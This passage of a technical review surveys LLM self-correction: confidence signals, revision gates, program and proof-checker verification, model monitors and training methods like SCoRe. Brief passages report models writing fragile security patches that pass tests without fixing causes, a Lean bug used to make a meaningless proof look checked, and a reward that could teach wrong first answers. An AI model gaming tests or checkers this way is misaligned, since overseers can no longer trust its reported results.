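The program can compute the density without another model call, but checking the chunk requires a monitor, a second, small model that looks for a specific mistake. If the monitor finds one, the program inserts its advice directly into the reasoner's text, and the reasoner continues from there. The density therefore determines when to run the monitor but doesn't replace it.

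With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the complete system scored 95.9 percent on GSM8K and 94.5 percent on MATH-500. Removing the stage that checks the reasoning lowered these scores to 94.5 and 93.8 percent and reduced token use by about 5 percent. Dong and colleagues removed the keyword rule, the periodic checks and the small model together, so keyword density itself may have contributed nothing. A fairer test would compare the system with one that runs the same number of checks at random points. Althoubi's density of hedging words is the closest to a direct measurement, although it covers whole answers and only one kind of keyword. Its AUC was 0.61 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500.

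### Token probabilities

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

The entropy is 0.69 if the model gives 8 and 9 a probability of 50 percent each, and 0.06 if it gives one of them 99 percent. High entropy means several continuations had similar probabilities.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, combined entropy with a measure of how much the probabilities shift from one token to the next. Let p be the probabilities at one position, q those at the position before, and m the average of the two. The shift is

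D = ½ Σ p × ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q × ln(q/m)

which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 0.69 if they have no tokens in common. The program adds D and H at every position and takes the highest total as the answer's instability. It needs only one answer and the 50 most probable tokens at each position, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the answer.

On GSM8K, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across six models with up to 8 billion parameters, and on HotpotQA it ranged from 0.57 to 0.68. These scores are useful but modest, and they come almost entirely from entropy. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B on 300 problems, the AUC was 0.650 for the highest entropy alone, 0.511 for the shift alone, and 0.657 for the two combined. Even a sound answer is likely to contain some very large shifts, because different positions in a sentence need different words.

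The timing of the peak may also help predict whether an answer is right. In 100 answers by the same model, 46 percent were right when instability peaked in the first quarter of the text, compared with only 14 percent when it peaked in the second half, though that late group was small (two right out of 14). Chen and colleagues suggest that an early peak leaves the model time to recover. A later peak still went with lower accuracy when they looked at just the first 50 tokens of each answer, so running out of room doesn't fully explain the pattern.

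Instability can't reveal an error that the model makes with confidence. Chen and colleagues blame such errors for the result on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, where the signal completely reversed, with an AUC of 0.05. That result is a poor test of the signal because the scoring program probably rejected many correct choices for their format. Only about 8 of the 300 answers counted as right, far fewer than guessing would produce.

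A neural network can learn patterns in confidence values that a single peak misses. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small network on labelled solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, giving it only the sequence of confidence values, one per token. On new questions, it predicted correctness better than the average confidence near the end of the solution did, at every length they tried. The values near the end were generally the most informative, which fits Chen and colleagues' result for late peaks.

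The probability of the final answer can be a poor guide to whether it is correct. Extended reasoning often determines the answer before the model writes it down, so a high probability may show only that the answer follows from the reasoning. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict correctness. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the answer's log probability was positive with extended reasoning off and negative with it on. Althoubi interprets this as a reversal of the signal, but the weight also depends on the other five signals, and for Qwen3-32B it was negative in both modes. The entropy of the answer tokens was no more consistent, with an AUC that ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across benchmarks for a single model.

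A program can act on token probabilities before the answer is complete. In *Reflective Confidence* (2025), generation pauses when the model's confidence over a group of tokens falls below a threshold. The model then gets the problem and its partial reasoning, with instructions to find and correct any flaw. The program adds the correction to the reasoning, and the model continues from there. Detecting the drop doesn't take another model call, but the correction does. The low-confidence reasoning also stays in the prompt, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed that this can make the next attempt more likely to repeat the same mistake.

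### Internal activations

At each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A *probe* is a small classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, that predicts from a hidden state whether the answer is right. Each prediction takes very little compute because the model has already computed the hidden state.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to judge whether the intermediate answers that reasoning models produce are correct. The probe was accurate, and its confidence scores closely matched how often the answers were right. Some of the information about correctness was present before the model had finished writing the answer. Using the probe to decide when to stop reduced the number of generated tokens by 24 percent with no loss of performance. The models had often kept reasoning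 after reaching the right answer, so in this case the signal was more useful for stopping early than for prompting further reasoning.

A probe can also trigger a request for help. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a probe's lowest score determines whether a student model asks a teacher questions. The probe's Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B, where 0 is perfect. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how often each model was right. If 86 percent of a model's answers were right, a program that always predicted 86 percent would score 0.120.

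Probes can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar problems. Althoubi trained one on MATH-500, and its AUC was lower on the other benchmarks for six of the eight models. Length became a less accurate signal for all eight, so the probe transferred somewhat better, but a developer should still test it on the kind of question the loop will handle.

### Can these signals choose the right answers to revise?

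Zhang tested 29 open models on three benchmarks: BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from statements about correlations. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark, including 9 of the 26 on Corr2Cause.

The wording of the revision prompt changes what a gate has to predict. Of the five prompts in the BoolQ experiment, one was neutral, two pressed the model to keep its answer, and two pressed it to switch. Stronger pressure to switch produced more harmful changes than useful ones. A gate fitted to one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model and first answers.

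Zhang's gates use only information from the first answer: its format and length, summaries of its token probabilities, how close the competing answers were, and whether the answer in the text matches the one the model scores highest. A statistical model trained on labelled examples predicts which revisions will help and which will do harm, and the program revises an answer only if the prediction passes a threshold. This avoids generating the revisions that the gate blocks, whereas a rule that compares the old answer with the new one needs both.

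The results vary widely. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, revising every answer lowered the score by 8.5 points, while using the gate raised it by 5.2. The gate accepted 276 revisions that corrected a wrong answer and 106 that made a correct one wrong. With Qwen3-Coder, revising every answer raised the score by 27.6 points, but using the gate eliminated that entire gain.

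That gain may have come from the revision prompt leading Qwen3-Coder to give the more common answer far more often, rather than from better reasoning. Three other models have exactly the same first-answer score on Corr2Cause, 84.77 percent, which suggests that each gave the same answer to every question. Qwen3-Coder's revised score is just below that.

Comparing a gate only with the first answers can make it look better than it is. For a set of N answers, its two gains are

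gain over never revising = (useful revisions allowed − harmful revisions allowed) / N

gain over always revising = (harmful revisions blocked − useful revisions blocked) / N

With Llama-3.1-8B, revision and the gate together raised accuracy by 26 points over the first answers, but the gate contributed only 0.6 of those points. By Zhang's counts, it blocked 20 of 44 harmful revisions and 12 of 381 useful ones, for a net gain of 8 answers out of 1,319. The DeepSeek gate allowed 66 percent of the harmful revisions and only 46 percent of the useful ones, so a gate that allowed the same number at random would probably have scored higher.

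The gate beat both never revising and always revising in 29 of the 78 combinations that have a gate result: 19 of 25 on BoolQ, 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Several of those wins were by only one or two questions. Zhang also had a selector choose one of the three policies for each combination, but the chosen policy scored below the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations.

### Why an error isn't the same as a useful revision

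A perfect error detector would make a good gate because it would put no right answers at risk and would waste calls only on wrong answers that stay wrong. Real signals leave a mixture of right and wrong answers on each side of the threshold, so the change in accuracy depends on the recovery and harm rates among the answers the gate selects.

Suppose a signal divides 200 answers into two groups of 100.

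| Group | Wrong at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Net change from revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 60 | 5% | 50% | 3 fixed, 20 spoiled: −17 |
| High confidence | 20 | 80% | 2.5% | 16 fixed, 2 spoiled: +14 |

The low-confidence group might consist of questions beyond the model's ability, where a second attempt is just another guess. The errors in the high-confidence group might be arithmetic slips that a second pass easily corrects. A gate that revised the answers most likely to be wrong would select the low-confidence group and lose 17 answers. A gate trained on the outcomes of revisions could learn to select the high-confidence group instead.

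Zhang therefore trained the gates on useful and harmful changes, not just on errors. These changes can be rare, which makes the task harder to learn. With Qwen2.5-72B on BoolQ, for instance, the gate allowed only five useful revisions and three harmful ones among 3,270 questions.

Format problems may explain some of the gates' success. On GSM8K, gates that used only the answer's format typically beat the first answers by 0.6 points. But they saved almost no revision tokens because they revised nearly everything, so the gain came from the revision. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B both had suspiciously low first-answer scores on GSM8K, with Gemma at just 21 percent. In such cases a gate could do well by spotting bad formatting, and a developer could get the same benefit by fixing the first prompt.

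Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. The surviving records don't show for every gate that the training and test questions were separate, or that nobody used the test answers to choose its settings. Three gates that supposedly revised every answer have different accuracy from always revising, though the two should be identical. The counts of allowed revisions come from separate summaries, and Zhang couldn't confirm that they cover the same questions as the accuracy figures. The study also leaves out commercial frontier models and doesn't test whether a gate fitted to one model works on another.

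Althoubi tested whether formulas that predict if an answer is right transfer between models. A formula fitted to one family of models usually ranked another family's answers nearly as well as its own, but its probabilities could be far off. When Althoubi applied the formula for Gemma 3 to Olmo 3, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a formula fitted to Olmo 3. Because a gate compares the predicted probability with a threshold, a developer who changes the model should refit the formula on labelled answers from the new one.

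## How much does an outside check change the result?

With an outside check, a loop that was losing right answers can find many more. In one test, GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 graph problems when it answered once, 2 when it checked its own work, and 38 when a short program checked it instead. The gain depends on how many wrong answers the check accepts, and in fields other than puzzles and formal mathematics, most checks accept some.

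### Why a program can catch what the model misses

A model that checks its own answer often repeats the misunderstanding that produced it. Checking with a program avoids this. To check the number of the gardener's trees, a program can list the planting positions (0, 5, 10 and so on up to 40 metres) and count them. It gets 9, so it rejects an answer of 8, however convincing the reasoner's steps look.

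If the model writes the check, its mistake can still get in, because the model chooses what the code tests even though the code runs independently of its reasoning. In Python, the expression range(0, 40, 5) lists the positions from 0 to 35, because a range excludes its end point. A model that left out the last tree could easily write that line, and the program would then return the same wrong answer, 8. Reflexion's self-written tests had the same weakness.

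A check is *sound* if it accepts no wrong answers, so its recall is 100 percent. A *partial* check detects only some errors, like a test suite that tries ten inputs out of millions. Suppose a suite passes every right program and fails 90 percent of wrong ones, and the loop restarts until a program passes. By the restart formula given earlier, a model that is right 80 percent of the time ends up right 98 percent of the time, but a model that is right 10 percent of the time reaches only 53 percent. A partial check therefore gives the least assurance on the problems hardest for the model. With a sound check, every accepted answer is right, and the loop can report the remaining problems as unsolved.

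Some checks give advice as well as a verdict. For example, a test suite can report only that a program failed, or it can also give the input that caused the failure. The controller needs only the verdict to decide when to stop. Researchers can test whether the advice helps the reasoner by withholding it.

### GPT-4 against a sound verifier

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran that experiment on four sets of 100 problems:

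- The Game of 24, described earlier.
- Graph colouring, in which the model gives each point in a network one of a fixed number of colours so that no two connected points match.
- Blocksworld, in which it plans a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic with misleading names, so that a move might require "pain" to be true of an object.

GPT-4 always produced the answers, and either GPT-4 or a program checked them. The program evaluated the arithmetic, compared the colours at the two ends of each connection, or simulated the plan. These programs use only the rules of the problem, so they would also be available in real use, unlike oracle labels. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and each new prompt included all the earlier answers and feedback.

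Stechly and colleagues then reduced the program's feedback in stages, first to the earliest error and then to a statement only that the answer was wrong. Finally, they removed the feedback and the earlier answers, so GPT-4 got just the original prompt each time until the program accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Setup | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
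|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as monitor | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program lists every error | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Program gives the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program reports only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program checks up to 15 fresh tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Program checks up to 25 fresh tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Majority vote of 15, no check | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

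Having GPT-4 check its own answers raised the score only on Blocksworld, while having an outside program check them raised it on every task. Voting over 15 answers did no better than giving one. GPT-4 often produced a right answer among its tries, but it needed the program to identify which one was right.

A separate test of GPT-4's verdicts helps explain the losses.

| GPT-4 as monitor | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
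|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 89.6% | 93.5% | 81.4% | 99.5% |
| Specificity | 79.3% | 4.2% | 84.5% | 2.9% |

On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer, whether it was right or wrong. The loop therefore discarded correct answers and continued to the attempt limit, by which time the answers had got worse. The Blocksworld figures need some caution because they imply that 82 percent of the verdicts were correct, while the paper gives 72 percent.

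The Game of 24 result is more puzzling, because GPT-4 looks like a decent monitor there. At these rates, a single fresh restart should have added about 3 points, but the loop lowered the score by 2. That is a difference of only two puzzles, and the rates may have been worse on the answers that came up in the loop. Bad advice can also hurt results even when the monitor's verdicts are fairly good. GPT-4's critiques went into the next prompt, and many were wrong. It tended to suggest incorrect solutions to the number puzzles, and on graph colouring it complained about connections that didn't exist.

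Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters much less than earlier work claimed. That fits the results on three of the four tasks, where fresh tries did about as well as detailed feedback once the loop allowed 25 of them. Fresh tries also take less compute, since the prompt doesn't grow with every failure.

Blocksworld is an exception. Naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87 percent, far more than chance would explain, while 25 fresh tries reached only 72 percent. An error message for a plan identifies the failed move and its missing condition, so the model can often repair the plan by inserting a step. In graph colouring, by contrast, changing a colour to fix one connection may break another. But the same kind of message didn't help on Mystery Blocksworld, which is logically the same problem. Such messages seem to help only if the model knows the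 subject well enough to act on them.

This version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores are now only of historical interest. Models have probably come closer to programs at checking answers to such puzzles, since the newer models that revised their own satisfiability answers changed very few correct ones to wrong ones. A program that checks the rules still takes very little compute, and its verdicts are guaranteed to be correct whichever model produces the answers.

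### Tests that miss the point

Ordinary software rarely comes with a reliable way to check that it is correct. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious security vulnerabilities. In some runs, the models worked with a validator and could try again. Across all scenarios, few patches blocked every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behavior. The models often added fragile code that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause, and a loop that stops when the tests pass would accept that code.

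Many automated tools check for something narrow, such as whether a program crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that such tools detect.

A formal proof can cover every case at once. Proof checkers such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq accept a proof written in a formal language only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof writing is one of the best uses of language models because a model can invent nonsense without doing harm. The checker rejects the invalid proof, and the agent has to try again.

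### Machine-checked work in 2026

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report on the project, describes part of the method. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash.

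Replacing a fuzz test with a proof turns a partial check into a sound one for the same property. A fuzz test finds only the crashes that its inputs trigger, whereas the proof rules out a crash on any input within the limit. While building the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A proof checker can reject a bad step but can't organise the work, and Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The effort succeeded after the researchers introduced a shared graph of theorem statements, which the agents used to choose what to prove next.

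Anthropic estimates that the failed attempts supplied about 7 percent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. A theorem that has passed the checker remains valid even if the rest of the attempt fails. When Thought-ICS backtracked, nothing guaranteed that the steps it kept were correct.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, general-purpose tools and no researcher steering the work. The agents had to prove 60 statements, the last of which was the theorem itself. For each statement, an agent wrote a proof, built and checked it with Lean's tools in its own sandbox, and submitted it to a shared branch, where a grader checked it. A wrong proof could therefore fail before any other agent built on it. The team finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first project, but it had a head start because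 the researchers supplied the intermediate statements and 47 results from the earlier proof.

An agent can also follow the checker's output while it writes. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) gave Claude a live view of the proof assistant Isabelle, similar to what a human user sees, and asked it to formalise a recent result in financial mathematics. When Claude Fable 5 reached its usage limit, Claude Opus 5 continued from the current state of the proof and Fable's notes. The finished proof took three weeks and more than 100,000 lines. Traytel mostly encouraged the models to keep going, and knew too little about the subject to have had a good way to tell whether the proof was right without Isabelle.

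### What a checked proof leaves out

A checker confirms that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but the theorem may leave out something the user cares about. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic's library proofs apply to particular entry points and to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A program could meet those conditions and still calculate the wrong result.

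jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) relates what happened when automated tests ran a Lean-verified program 105 million times. The tests found no memory errors in the application code. They did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become cheaper, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the argument holds regardless. If a model writes both the program and the specification, it can make the same mistake in both, as with the missing tree.

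The software around a checker can have faults too. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in Lean to make a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem look as if it had been checked. The bug, since patched, was in a function that extracts pieces of text and was not a soundness bug in the kernel, the core that checks proofs. For important results, a second independent checker gives some protection against such faults, and Anthropic used one on its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

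### A strong model as the monitor

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, which a proof checker can't read. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) tried to get some of the benefits of a proof checker from a language model. One model plays every role, without web search, code or other tools. This is still intrinsic self-correction, but the monitor is much stricter than in the loops described earlier.

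1. The reasoner writes a solution. Its prompt asks for rigour, and for partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its 32,768 reasoning tokens in the first step, so this gives it a second allowance.
3. The monitor goes through the solution and writes a bug report. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete.
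4. In an optional step, the model reviews the bug report and deletes false alarms.
5. The reasoner revises the solution, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes the monitor five times out of five. It rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

The monitor's prompt forbids it to repair anything. After a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on the error but still checks any independent parts of the proof. After a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues, so an early gap doesn't hide a later error. If the reasoner disagrees with the bug report, its instructions are to rewrite the passage more clearly.

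The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. The evaluation project MathArena had given the same models a simpler procedure, in which each wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked its best, and they scored 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 percent respectively. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini on a university competition, where it scored 94.5 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for the model alone.

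These gains are large, and the second comes from an outside evaluation, but they don't show how much the monitor contributed. The pipeline gives the model far more room to reason than a single answer does, and Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure several times to get a correct solution. They didn't measure the monitor's recall or specificity, but they report from experience that it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes objects to steps that any mathematician would accept.

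### When repeated checks help

The rule of five passes is meant for a monitor whose mistakes vary from run to run. If each check misses a fatal error 20 percent of the time and the checks are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent.

The same rule can also reject correct proofs. If each check raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time, a correct proof passes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. When a false alarm occurs, the review in step 4 can delete it, or the reasoner can clarify the passage and submit the proof again. Resubmitting only adds another round, provided that the revision doesn't introduce a real error.

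Repeating a check can't catch an error that the model never detects. If 10 of 100 wrong proofs contain such an error, and one check misses each of the other 90 with probability 20 percent, a single check accepts 28 of the 100 on average. Five checks accept about 10, and fifty would accept about the same number. Revision may increase that number, because the reasoner rewrites until a proof passes, and a rewrite can replace an error the monitor detects with one it doesn't.

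In practice, checks can be far from independent, as the nine checks per answer in Thought-ICS were. To catch the errors that every check misses, a pipeline needs a monitor with different weaknesses, such as another model or a program.

### When an imperfect check stops the loop too early

When the monitor accepts a wrong answer, the loop ends and any remaining attempts go unused. Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* using TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in code. In each of 100 tasks, the reasoner received a TikZ program and an instruction for changing the picture, such as removing a shark's teeth. Compiling the code shows that it is valid, but not whether it removed the teeth or the fins, so in most versions of the loop a language model scored each attempt. The loop stopped when an attempt got full marks or after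 five rounds. Eight people rated the pictures separately.

The monitors accepted too many imperfect diagrams. When Gemini 3 Flash judged its own work from the code and the images, it accepted 95 percent of the perfect diagrams at its best cutoff, but 29 percent of all the diagrams it accepted were imperfect. When Qwen3-VL-30B did the same, 72 percent of the diagrams it accepted were imperfect. More elaborate monitors, which checked a list of properties or wrote code to analyse the image, did no better overall.

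Gemini got about 75 of the 100 diagrams right on its first attempt, and checking its own work from the images added only two. Reux and colleagues also tried a monitor that compared each picture with versions people had rated perfect. It gave a score but no advice, and the total rose to as many as 85. This monitor relies on an oracle label, but the result shows that Gemini could repair more of its diagrams when the loop stopped at the right time. When the reasoner is strong and the monitor is lenient, it therefore makes sense to require more than one acceptance before stopping, as the olympiad pipeline does.

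Advice improved Qwen's results more than an accurate signal of when to stop. Qwen began with 20 to 24 perfect diagrams and reached 33 to 36 with Gemini's feedback. With an accurate score but no advice, it reached only 28 to 30. It reached the same range with a fake monitor that ignored the picture and always replied that the change hadn't been made. The fake monitor lowered Gemini's total because it made Gemini rework diagrams that were already right.

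Reux and colleagues read 138 examples of feedback, along with the diagrams before and after, to find out what made the feedback useful. Feedback that led to a perfect diagram located the fault, explained what to change, covered every remaining error and kept to the original instruction. Correct feedback often failed to do at least one of these. Even good feedback sometimes failed because Qwen reformatted the code or added comments, which didn't change the diagram.

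## Can training make self-correction reliable?

Training can prevent most of the cases in which a model changes a right answer to a wrong one while revising, and can modestly raise the share of wrong answers it corrects. But much of the improvement from training appears in the first answer, before any revision. Models trained to reason at length already check their work within a single response, and another round of unaided revision usually changes their accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

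### Why imitating corrections doesn't work well

The obvious way to teach self-correction is to collect wrong answers followed by right ones and train the model to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. One set of examples contained the model's own successful revisions, and another paired each wrong answer with a separately sampled right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which the first answer was right and the second remained right. Figures in the table are percentages of the 500 test problems, and the last row is their own method, SCoRe.

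| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful revisions and right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Joined pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Joined pairs and right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

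The model trained only on successful revisions had no examples of leaving an answer alone, and it spoiled even more right answers than before. The model trained on joined pairs, including examples where a right answer was kept, never fixed or broke an answer on its second attempt. Kumar and colleagues call this *behaviour collapse*. They measured how much text changed between attempts and found that models trained by imitation often made no edits. Copying the first answer is probably easy to learn, because it predicts most of the second answer whenever the two are similar.

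The examples also contain the mistakes of the model that produced them, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. As training on joined pairs continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, with code, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8 percent of faulty programs written by another model after this training, up from 47.3 percent, but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy on HumanEval from 56.1 to 54.3 percent.

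In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore practises on its current mistakes. But it can still fail to learn self-correction, because it earns full marks on the training problems whether it repairs a wrong first answer or gets the first answer right and repeats it. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, ordinary reinforcement learning led to the second behaviour.

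### How SCoRe rewards improvement

SCoRe gives the model two attempts at each problem. After the first, the model is told that there might be an error and asked to correct it if so. During training, a program scores both attempts against the answer key, or against tests for code, but neither is available when the model is in use.

1. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can't do better by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to improve the second.
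2. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1. The table shows the total reward with α set to 2 as an example.

| First and second attempt | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|
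| Wrong, then right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, then right | 2 | 2 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, changing a right answer to a wrong one earns the same total reward as correcting a wrong one. The bonus could in principle make a corrected error worth more than two right answers, which would teach the model to get its first answer wrong. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy on MATH was 60.0 percent with or without the bonus.

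On MATH, the harm rate (the share of initially right answers that became wrong) fell from 30.0 to 2.3 percent, and the recovery rate (the share of initially wrong answers that became right) rose from 9.7 to 14.5 percent. The widely quoted fall from 15.8 to 1.4 percent measures the same harm as a share of all problems. At the original rates, a second attempt improves overall accuracy only if starting accuracy is below about 24 percent. At the new rates, that threshold is about 86 percent, mostly because the harm rate is lower.

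Kumar and colleagues' headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between the original model's loss of 11.2 points on its second attempt and SCoRe's gain of 4.4. Most of that gain therefore comes from removing a loss that a developer could have avoided by not asking for a revision. The model's first answers also improved by 7.4 points. When the researchers trained the model for a single attempt instead, it reached 61.8 percent on its first answer. SCoRe's final 64.4 percent is only 2.6 points better, or 13 problems, and requires a second answer. Both stages contributed to the 4.4-point gain between attempts, which fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

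The results on code were stronger. After training on MBPP, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 52.4 percent of HumanEval's 164 problems on its first attempt and 64.6 percent on its second. That is a gain of 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the original model. The training covered only one round of correction, so later rounds may help less.

This kind of training needs some successful corrections to reward. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that these are too rare for a model to learn much from them through ordinary reinforcement learning, and creates more by pairing sampled attempts. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), models that reasoned poorly in Korean didn't learn to correct themselves in Korean. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, uses stages, as SCoRe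 does. It first trains on many revisions of one shared first attempt, then trains the first attempt and the revision together.

### Training the monitor as well

SCoRe has no step in which the model judges its answer, so it has no equivalent of an error flag. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to alternate between solving and verifying. The model solves the problem again if it judges its solution incorrect, and stops if it judges it correct. It first learns by imitating examples that contain up to four attempts, with more attempts for harder problems. The failed attempts are the model's own, but it isn't trained to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning then rewards correctness, either of the final answer alone or of every solution and verdict.

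S²R raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0 to 84.4 percent, but the starting model had no instruction training, and its developers' own instruction-trained version scored 83.2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had such training, rose from 48.0 to 55.0 percent with S²R. Ma and colleagues also find that reinforcement learning made the models fix more wrong answers and change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

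Ma and colleagues also compared two ways of verifying answers. Models tend to check an answer by solving the problem again. Qwen2.5-Math-7B caught 57 percent of wrong answers this way and passed 91 percent of right ones. After training to verify without solving the problem again, it caught 68 percent and passed 83 percent. Ma and colleagues preferred the second method because they considered it less biased towards approval. But the change mostly made the models stricter. The percentage of wrong answers caught minus the percentage of right answers flagged, which determines how much a fresh restart helps, rose only from 48 to 51 points for this model and fell from 58 to 46 for Qwen2-7B.

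*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reduced the verdict to a single token, which either ends the response or starts a refinement. Training first teaches the model to prefer stopping after right answers and refining after wrong ones, and then teaches it to follow a wrong answer with a correct solution. In one example, the price of carrots starts at $120 and rises by $6 a year for three years. The model counted only two years of increases and answered $132, then produced the refinement token and reached $138.

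With ReVISE, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 28.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 26.2 percent when it was trained on correct sampled solutions. Its verdicts on its own answers had an AUC of 0.76, and refining an answer worked better than either keeping the first one or starting over. However, the comparison may have disadvantaged the new attempts, because they were sampled at a temperature of 0.7 while the refinements always used the most probable token.

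*Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge each step of a solution and redo the solution from the first wrong step. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the initial critiques. A program kept a critique of a wrong solution only if the repair reached the right answer, and a critique of a right solution only if it found no errors. A second round of training added the trained model's critiques of its own solutions.

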